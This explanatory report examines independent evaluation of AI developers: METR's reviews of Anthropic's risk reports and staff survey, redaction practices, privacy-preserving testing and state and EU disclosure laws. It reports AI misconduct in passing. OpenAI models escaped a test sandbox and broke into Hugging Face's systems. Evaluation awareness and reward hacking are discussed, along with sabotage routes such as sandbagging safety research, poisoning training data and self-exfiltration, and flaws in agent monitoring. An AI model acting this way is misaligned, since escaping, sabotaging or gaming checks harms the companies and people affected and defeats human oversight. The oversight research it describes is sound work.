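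The second assessment followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the models' behaviour. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, after OpenAI agreed to further visits. Even so, they could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

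Both assessments were short and narrow, so Charnock and colleagues want to make the arrangement permanent. The developer and evaluators would first agree on the scope, which should include at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and model alignment. The evaluators would then get access to the relevant systems, staff and documents. They could ask for more during the work, and the developer would have to explain any refusal.

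The evaluators would stay on continuously, because a company's internal systems can change soon after a visit. A serious incident or a major change would trigger a targeted investigation. The contract would protect the evaluators from legal action for work within the agreed scope, require them to disclose conflicts of interest, and prohibit payments that depend on their findings.

The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could correct errors and remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but the evaluators would control the text. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and the evaluators could take serious unresolved problems to the board or a similar body. Eventually, they could take the most serious cases to a government.

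Having outside evaluators work inside the company would involve more risk for the developer than ordinary testing. Evaluators might overhear trade secrets or find evidence that matters in a lawsuit, and a company that volunteered could be harmed by its openness while less careful competitors avoided scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues suggest company laptops, supervised workspaces and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. They also mention an exit clause that would let a developer stop publication. The clause might persuade more companies to take part, but it would give developers back the control over publication that the paper's reporting rules are meant to limit.

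Working in a developer's office for months could also make evaluators reluctant to criticise their hosts. Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluators' co-workers elsewhere check the findings periodically. Kalkar and colleagues are more sceptical of embedding evaluators, because they think it makes evaluation on the developer's terms seem normal. But METR would have had great difficulty finding the labelling flaw from outside, so I think it is better to keep the access and strengthen the evaluators' right to publish.

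The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators. Dario Amodei of Anthropic offered a team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of internal risk assessors. He said the company should not be able to remove findings just because they were unfavourable. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee level" access, but the pilot programme OpenAI announced in November appears to be much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

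## What did METR find when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports?

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times since October 2025. Its reviewers have generally agreed with the company that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but have been less satisfied with Anthropic's reasons for thinking so. In November 2026, they also doubted whether the company had still been below one of its own thresholds that summer.

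### The pilot report, October 2025

Anthropic wrote its pilot report as practice for duties it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. They considered nine routes to such an outcome, including a model deliberately doing poor work on safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, or copying itself out of the company.

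Three claims about Claude Opus 4 supported the conclusion: it was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review and samples of data from its alignment tests. It also filled in a checklist of assumptions that METR expected the report's argument to depend on, and let METR interview key employees. METR's follow-up questions included whether anyone at Anthropic had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it.

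METR agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not hide what it was doing on complex tasks. METR's main objection was that the model might not need to write out simple reasoning about a misaligned goal, so Anthropic's tests could miss that reasoning. METR considered this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4, so the objection only slightly reduced its confidence.

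Some of METR's smaller objections also concerned whether the evidence supported the claims. Anthropic had cited Opus 4's weakness against jailbreaks as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans, and METR replied that the two were almost unrelated. Anthropic had argued that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be less capable, because Anthropic would then use it less. METR could imagine a model doing so anyway, to mislead researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity. METR also wanted Anthropic to identify the evidence that would have changed its conclusion if it had come out differently, a request similar to STREAM's falsification condition.

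Anthropic addressed many of METR's criticisms before either document came out. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a note explaining how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Opus 4 and an earlier model. Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power but kept the estimate private, which METR thought appropriate.

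### The sabotage report on Opus 4.6, March 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. METR read a draft of the internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. METR again agreed with the conclusion but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It was most concerned about evaluation awareness, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

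METR (2026) acknowledged that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Its agreement therefore depended partly on events after the model's release.

METR reviewed both Anthropic's original report and a revision that Anthropic sent it on March 3. METR advised readers to use its review of the original, and expected Anthropic to change the public report along the lines of the revision. By August, Anthropic listed as a limitation of its misalignment assessment that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed. It had also raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). METR's criticism may not have influenced either change, since Anthropic had more capable models by then.

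### The staff survey, May 2026

The February 2026 Risk Report covered a different danger, that a model could automate scientific research, including AI research. Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe this way. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, and that AI research would be an early proxy for other fields because the company understood it best.

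To show that the model was not close, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative. Besides the published summary, METR received the survey questions, an account of how Anthropic had followed up on the answers, and some results from the company's monitoring for signs of faster progress.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Five of the 16 respondents initially gave an answer other than "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

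METR found the following problems with the survey. It rated a problem as significant if the problem created meaningful uncertainty about a claim but didn't change the report's main conclusion.

| Problem | METR's rating |
|---|---|
| The lowest available answer covered every probability below 50 percent | Significant |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant |
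| Only 16 people took part | Minor |
| The title and labels may have encouraged low-risk answers | Minor |
| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| Anthropic's summary left out the word "modest" | Minor |

The answer options were too coarse, and surveying more people would not have fixed that. If all 16 participants had put the chance at 40 percent, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. But a 40 percent chance is far too high to support a claim of very low risk. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people enter any percentage.

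Small samples add their own uncertainty. Even if all 16 had clearly answered no, and Anthropic had picked them at random from its researchers, up to about 17 percent of the whole research staff could have disagreed:

0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05

If 17 percent of the staff thought the model met the threshold, a random group of 16 would still include none of those people about one time in twenty. METR probably rated this problem as minor because a larger survey with the same answer choices would have been little better.

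The survey's framing could also have influenced respondents. Anthropic called it the "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the safety level at stake, and told respondents that it was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. It placed the crucial question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, so an employee who was unsure could tell which answer the company expected.

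Following up with only five people is risky for a similar reason. Employees who misread the question could have overstated or understated the model's capabilities. Anthropic checked only the answers that implied high risk, so it could correct overstatements but not understatements. Employees may also find it harder to defend a worrying answer in conversation than to tick it on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

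One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted them with the others. The original version of METR (2026) objected to this. An accurate report would have said that fifteen people put the chance below 50 percent, some only after a follow-up, and that one did not directly answer. This one answer matters because there were only 16, and this person's first response had pointed towards higher risk.

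METR doubted the respondents' judgement because its own randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's estimates of that effect. It especially doubted that staff could judge the best possible performance of a model they had not used for long. It recommended that Anthropic report what access respondents had to the model, and for how long.

METR also found problems with the argument built on the survey. Anthropic had not explained why it expected AI research to be automated before dangerous work in fields such as biology. METR thought this order was probably right but wanted an argument for it, ideally with evidence comparing models with experts in each field.

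METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. Suppose researchers spend 20 percent of their time on a project choosing what to study and 80 percent writing code, running experiments and analysing results. If AI did the second part almost instantly, the project would take about a fifth of the time, even though the researchers would still choose every direction. In practice, the gain would be smaller because experiments have to wait for computing power. But a survey about whether AI could replace a researcher might not detect even a large speed-up of this kind.

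Anthropic's response to the review was limited. METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its summary, so METR removed those two issues from an updated version of the review. The other problems, which could not be fixed by editing a few words, remained.

### How a true conclusion can be badly supported

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It had run its own tests of the model, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. If METR had relied only on Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It would also have asked for much more information and might have rated some of the problems as critical.

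Whether a conclusion is true and whether a particular piece of evidence supports it are separate questions. As with Northway's virology test, much depends on how likely the same result would have been if the model had the ability. Suppose a reader starts with a 10 percent suspicion that a model can replace a researcher. If it can't, the survey gives the all-clear 95 percent of the time. If it can, the coarse answers and the framing still produce an all-clear 60 percent of the time. After an all-clear, the suspicion is

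(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.066

The survey lowers the estimated probability that the model has this ability only from 10 percent to about 7. If a model with the ability had just a 5 percent chance of going unnoticed through months of public use, and nobody noticed anything, the probability would fall to about 0.35 percent. These numbers are invented, but METR reasoned in the same way, and most of its reassurance came from outside Anthropic's report.

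This matters because much of the outside evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. A company can't justify releasing a model with evidence from months of uneventful public use after the release, and it may never have such evidence for a model it keeps internal. If Anthropic had given the same survey to staff using a model that could replace a junior researcher, it might have received similar answers. METR stressed that neither the report nor its review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had when the review came out.

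### "Not yet by a factor of 2", November 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version of its threshold for automated AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI is the cause, rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power. This definition covers the possibility METR said the February report had missed, since progress can double while people still direct the work.

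Anthropic's August report covered its models as of July 15. The company rated the risk from automated research as low. In the public version, it acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also read the private version. The review was part of a larger investigation of the pace of research at Anthropic, for which the company gave METR access to internal data and researchers from August 12 to October 29. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold by then.

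These two judgements are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to alert a company before the danger becomes serious. A company can therefore cross one while the immediate risk is still low. The disagreement was about whether Anthropic should already have given that warning.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private wording. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

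The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader could not tell from it whether that estimate was 1.2 or 1.97. The difference matters because the threshold is exactly two. If an estimate of 1.97 has a symmetric uncertainty with a standard deviation of only 0.2, the true value has about a 44 percent chance of being above two. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would reduce that chance, but not enough to make "not yet" a natural description.

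METR's conclusion was also close to what Anthropic had written privately. Both thought it plausible that progress had more than doubled. Anthropic had already acknowledged much of the uncertainty that METR later publicized, but left it out of the sentence it published. This omission was harder to justify than withholding technical details, because admitting that the factor might exceed two would hardly have helped a competitor.

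Cotra went further than the reviewers. She concluded from METR's separate assessment of the pace of research in October that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report. Her conclusion does not conflict with the review, because hers was about the autumn and the review covered July.

In Anthropic's public reply, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, agreed with much of what METR had found. He accepted that AI was accelerating the company's work but thought it "hard to say exactly how much". He was responding to the October assessment, which METR published on the same day as the review. The remarks Brinsa quotes do not address the wording of the August report.

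In the same week, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones.

The amendment came five days after METR's review. METR had asked whether Anthropic was already over the threshold in July, and Anthropic did not concede that it was. The policy applies to progress that the company either observes or expects, so Anthropic could announce that it had met the threshold and still maintain that its August report was correct.

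### What a reviewer can see that the public cannot

A careful reader of the public documents could have found some of these faults. The gap between full automation and faster research is a weakness in the argument itself, and Anthropic had disclosed in the Opus 4.6 system card that five respondents had first given other answers. But the reader could not have known that one of the five never directly answered the question, or that the lowest option went up to 50 percent. Only someone who had read both the public and private versions of the August report could have noticed that they differed in emphasis.

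Reviewers can also check what a company has removed. Mowshowitz thought the August report was a moderately positive sign about Anthropic, provided that the company was not leaving out the worst material without saying so. Members of the public have to assume that it was not. In the pilot review, METR could compare the redacted and unredacted versions and confirm that Anthropic had marked every redaction and had reasonable grounds for each one.

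What reviewers can find depends on what they can see, and METR's access differed between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. For the review of the automated research section, METR had eleven weeks of access to other data, but it still worked from records and interviews and neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models.

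In the pilot review, METR also had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were honest, and it did not think its methods would have worked against a company trying to deceive it. A reviewer who receives a false summary of a survey may find the reasoning based on it sound. The reviews are therefore better at detecting weak arguments and selective wording than at detecting fabricated evidence.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the May review, although a veto would have been hard to hide because METR could tell people that a review was under way. Anthropic let METR publish its criticism without redactions. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the redacted information.

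The reviews also came late. METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research almost four months after July 15, the date the report covers. By then, the more urgent question was whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold since July.

Few other developers have let outsiders publish this kind of criticism of their risk assessments. Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's four-company exercise in early 2026, but METR wrote its own assessment of the risk instead of examining an argument that each company had published. The faults in Anthropic's reports are therefore not evidence that its reports are worse than its competitors'. Another company may have relied on an equally poor survey, or on a few conversations between managers, without any outsider seeing the questions.

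## What do companies withhold, and can readers still judge the conclusions?

Along with its November review of Anthropic's risk report, METR published the results of the larger investigation behind the review. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

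Anthropic had described its general approach three weeks earlier in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would give outside evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

### The reasons for withholding

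Developers can most easily justify withholding details that would help an attacker, such as the name of a pathogen, the steps of a working cyberattack or the wording of a jailbreak that still works. This reason doesn't cover the number of attempts, the experts' scores or the result that would have changed the decision, because none of those would help an attacker. Some dangerous details also become harmless later. A developer can usually describe how its model exploited a software flaw once the software company has repaired it and customers have installed the repair, but instructions for making a pathogen remain dangerous.

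Developers also keep test questions private so that later models don't learn the answers in training. This is a good reason to hide most of a test, but only while someone still uses it. Once Anthropic drops its DNA-screening test, for example, publishing it will no longer risk contaminating the results, though it might still help attackers.

Trade secret claims are harder for outsiders to assess. A company has a legitimate interest in protecting methods it paid to develop, and California's law on frontier AI allows developers to redact trade secrets from the documents it requires. However, almost any fact about how a company builds its models, including an embarrassing test result, has some commercial value. Trade secrecy is a fairly strong reason to withhold training methods, and elicitation techniques that would also improve a product, but a weak reason to withhold evidence about whether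 the company followed its own safety policy.

Anthropic gave a related reason for the redactions in METR's assessment, saying the information could speed up other AI developers. This is partly a public-interest argument, because if AI is already advancing too quickly for people to make it safe, spreading a faster way of doing research would increase the danger. But withholding the information also protects Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction.

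A list of the research problems that AI had made easier could show a competitor where to spend its money. The competitor would learn much less from Anthropic's overall rate of progress, which the company allowed METR to publish.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's staff time at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews, examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, and saw forecasts for a future model. According to Brinsa, the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

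Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence that METR could publish came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
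|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic would make as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. The 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of models or its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption produced the wider range, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

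METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic might tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, with the arrival of Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The scores for unreleased models don't fit that explanation, which makes a lasting change of pace more plausible. A company that published scores only for released models could therefore give an accurate but misleading picture of its progress.

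METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI:

1 + 0.20 × (2 − 1) = 1.2

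If AI supplied only 40 percent, the figure would be 1.6. The difference matters for predicting how better models will change the pace, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

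### What the redactions leave for readers to judge

The redaction terms were the same as for METR's review of the August risk report, so METR could tell readers when a redaction mattered. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements that don't come from using more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

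Readers can still judge part of the conclusion. The published analyses give a range of 1.1 to 2.9, close to METR's own range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Without the withheld evidence, readers would still have good reason to think that progress had sped up, but less reason to settle on a doubling.

Readers are much less able to judge what caused the acceleration and whether it will continue. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore have little more than METR's word to help them judge whether the pace will double again.

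Mowshowitz thinks the assessment implies that METR has a stronger case than the one it could publish. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another expert might have interpreted it differently. This makes the redactions a greater loss to readers, because a second opinion is most useful when the evidence is ambiguous.

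METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also disclosed three facts that could affect readers' trust. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

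### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Six weeks before the assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. She says there is no settled way to measure whether people could lose control of an AI system, and that companies' claims about this risk are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, so an evaluator who certifies them adds little. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, by forming hypotheses, looking for evidence and letting others examine it. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators to be honest, but not their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

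She expects three benefits. Companies could learn from one another's safety work. They now do this mainly through public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from fast progress than company employees do, could contribute. Readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

Cotra mainly wants competitors to copy safety methods, such as monitoring and alignment training, from what a company publishes, so the first benefit conflicts less with Anthropic's reason for its redactions than it seems to. If an Anthropic report led OpenAI to adopt a better way of detecting misbehaviour, OpenAI's models would become easier to supervise without necessarily improving any faster. A better-behaved model is often a better product too, but the argument about speeding up competitors is still much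 weaker for safety methods than for the research data that Anthropic withheld.

Protecting information from competitors conflicts more seriously with the other two benefits, because any evidence a company publishes for independent scientists is also available to its rivals. If the company publishes only the evaluator's verdict, readers can't judge the evaluator's work. METR's disclosure of the job offer helps readers judge METR's independence, but not whether it interpreted the training data correctly.

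How much a company can publish also depends on the subject. In a biology test, the developer can remove the pathogen's name and leave the scores, the baseline and the reasoning. In an assessment of AI research, the measurements that reveal the risk may also be the ones competitors most want. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property. For its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code, and Cotra still thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she can. METR's November assessment doesn't let readers do this nearly as well.

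### Statements, summaries, delays and confidential copies

| Remedy | What the public gets | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction statement | Notice that evidence is missing and whether it matters | The evaluator's interpretation of that evidence |
| Summary | The main results without the sensitive details | The writer's selection and counting |
| Delayed publication | The evidence, after a wait | The company's decisions in the meantime, and its promise to publish |
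| Confidential disclosure | A second opinion from another body | That body's competence and independence |
| Privacy-preserving test | A score, without the model's weights or the questions | The technology, and that the developer tested the right model |

A redaction statement can be reassuring or alarming. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed what it had cut: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. None of the cuts affected the conclusions, so readers could largely ignore them. Jurkovic and colleagues stated that Anthropic had cut nothing from their October review, although the company could have vetoed the whole document. The redaction statement in the November assessment was a warning that readers were missing most of the best evidence.

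But these statements usually cover only what a company removes from a finished text, so a company can avoid redactions by never putting the evidence in the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February risk report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the company only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying evidence.

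A summary's reliability depends on which evidence its writer selects, as Anthropic's account of its staff survey showed. Redwood Research argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that companies should compile the evidence relevant to a risk instead of publishing only a case for safety. A writer arguing for a conclusion has a reason to leave out evidence that weakens it. An outsider's summary, such as METR's account of the index scores, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it if the company decides which figures the outsider may use.

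Delayed publication works best for information that quickly loses its value to competitors. A competitor would probably gain little from Anthropic's 2026 research data in 2028. The public couldn't use the data to influence decisions in 2026, but a company that knew the data would come out on a fixed date would have more reason to summarise it fairly.

A delay can also give a company time to repair weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents, as it existed on and before July 21. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its production systems, but METR has not verified this. Readers of such a report can judge the old system but must trust the company about the current one.

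Confidential disclosure is now in dispute in Britain. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted assessment. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. But White said the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work.

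Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee. This distinction is sound, because competitors would learn nothing from a document that stayed within the committee. Anthropic's objection therefore has to rest on the risk of a leak, which White did not mention. The committee would need expert help to interpret training data, but unlike METR, it doesn't depend on Anthropic's goodwill for its future work.

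The public would still have to trust the committee's account, as it does with the attestations that STREAM allows.

### Testing a model without exposing secrets

In ordinary outside testing, the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's computers. The developer could record the questions, and the evaluator can't easily confirm which model answered. Privacy-preserving evaluation is meant to solve both problems.

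One approach uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. Suppose Northway won't hand over its model's weights and an evaluator won't reveal 500 virology questions. They first agree on a program that will run the test and output only the final score. The enclave's hardware produces a signed record of the program it has loaded, so both sides can check that nobody has changed the program. They then send in the weights and questions in encrypted form, and neither side sees the other's data.

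Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program. The evaluator also needs evidence that Northway supplied the model it actually uses, not a weaker one. A single score may hide reward hacking of the kind METR's reviewers found in GPT-5.4's work. If people need to read the answers, the program has to release more information, which may expose the secrets it was meant to protect.

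A cryptographic commitment is a cheaper way to show that a company has not changed a document. Northway could combine its release rule with a long random number, run both through a hash function and publish the resulting short code before the test. The code would reveal nothing useful about the rule. After the test, Northway would publish the rule and the random number, and anyone could repeat the calculation. If even one character had changed, the code would almost certainly be different. This would have let readers see that Northway broke its rule. However, Northway could also commit to five rules and later reveal only the most convenient one, so it would have to make all its commitments in a public register.

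Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove the result of a calculation without revealing its inputs. Anthropic could commit to its private progress data and prove that an agreed formula, applied to that data, gives a factor of 1.97. Such proofs are practical for simple arithmetic, but proving every step of a large AI model's computation takes far more computing power than running the model.

Readers would then know that Anthropic had done the sum correctly, but not whether the underlying data were accurate or whether the company had left out an inconvenient model. METR's conclusions about causes and bottlenecks also relied on interviews and on evidence that experts could interpret in several ways, so there is no agreed formula that a company could prove it had applied correctly.

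## What do laws and voluntary commitments require developers to disclose?

Most omissions from developers' safety reports are lawful. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but none of the three specifies how much detail about the tests a summary must include. The European Union requires far more detail, but most of it goes only to officials.

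California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the central part of SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Developers can comply with it by following a code of practice. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, sets out the duties for the most capable models.

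| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
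| What the public gets | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments and results | Same | Same, in machine-readable form, plus an audit report | Summaries of the framework and model report, where necessary |
| What only officials get | Summaries of risks from internal use | Same | Same | Full framework and model report |
| Test methods | No detail specified | Framework "in detail"; regulator can add rules | No detail specified | Tasks, scoring, elicitation, baselines and sample answers, for officials |
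| Outside evaluation | Developer reports how far it used any | Same | Same, plus a yearly audit of compliance | Required, with exceptions |
| Redactions | Trade secrets, security, public safety and legal duties; developer must explain them | Same | Same | For officials, only where national security law requires; for the public, also commercial secrets |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

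### Summaries without methods

By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, a large developer in California has to publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its own safety framework. It also has to summarize the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and anything else it did to follow the framework. A system card that contains this information is enough. The statute doesn't mention elicitation, the number of attempts, human baselines or statistical uncertainty, so a developer could probably omit all of them and still comply.

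CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a record of the bill's successive versions, shows that an earlier draft would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to hire an outside auditor every year. The final law has neither requirement. An analysis for the California Assembly described the bill's approach as "very light-touch".

Requiring only summaries also weakens the rule on redactions. A developer that redacts part of a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. But these duties don't apply to details that it leaves out of the summary. METR ran into this problem with Anthropic's February risk report.

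The laws also cover only some risks. New York and Illinois identically define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A cyberattack qualifies only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so the definition seems to exclude attacks in which a criminal closely directs the model. It also excludes the manipulation of voters. The EU's code, by contrast, always requires developers to assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed the code but reported no manipulation tests in its public card for GPT-5.5, and it has not published any it may have run for the EU.

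Disclosure requirements also depend on a company's revenue. A company with a frontier model and annual revenue of $400 million would have to publish basic facts in all three states, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but nothing about its risk assessments.

New York's law differs from California's in two ways that could affect what developers disclose about their test methods. First, a developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles risk, although this wording doesn't cover reports on individual models. Second, and more importantly, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could therefore ask for the number of attempts or the experts' scores without a new law. The legislature found that not all developers provide information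 that is "consistent and sufficient", which gives the office a reason to do so.

### The Illinois audit

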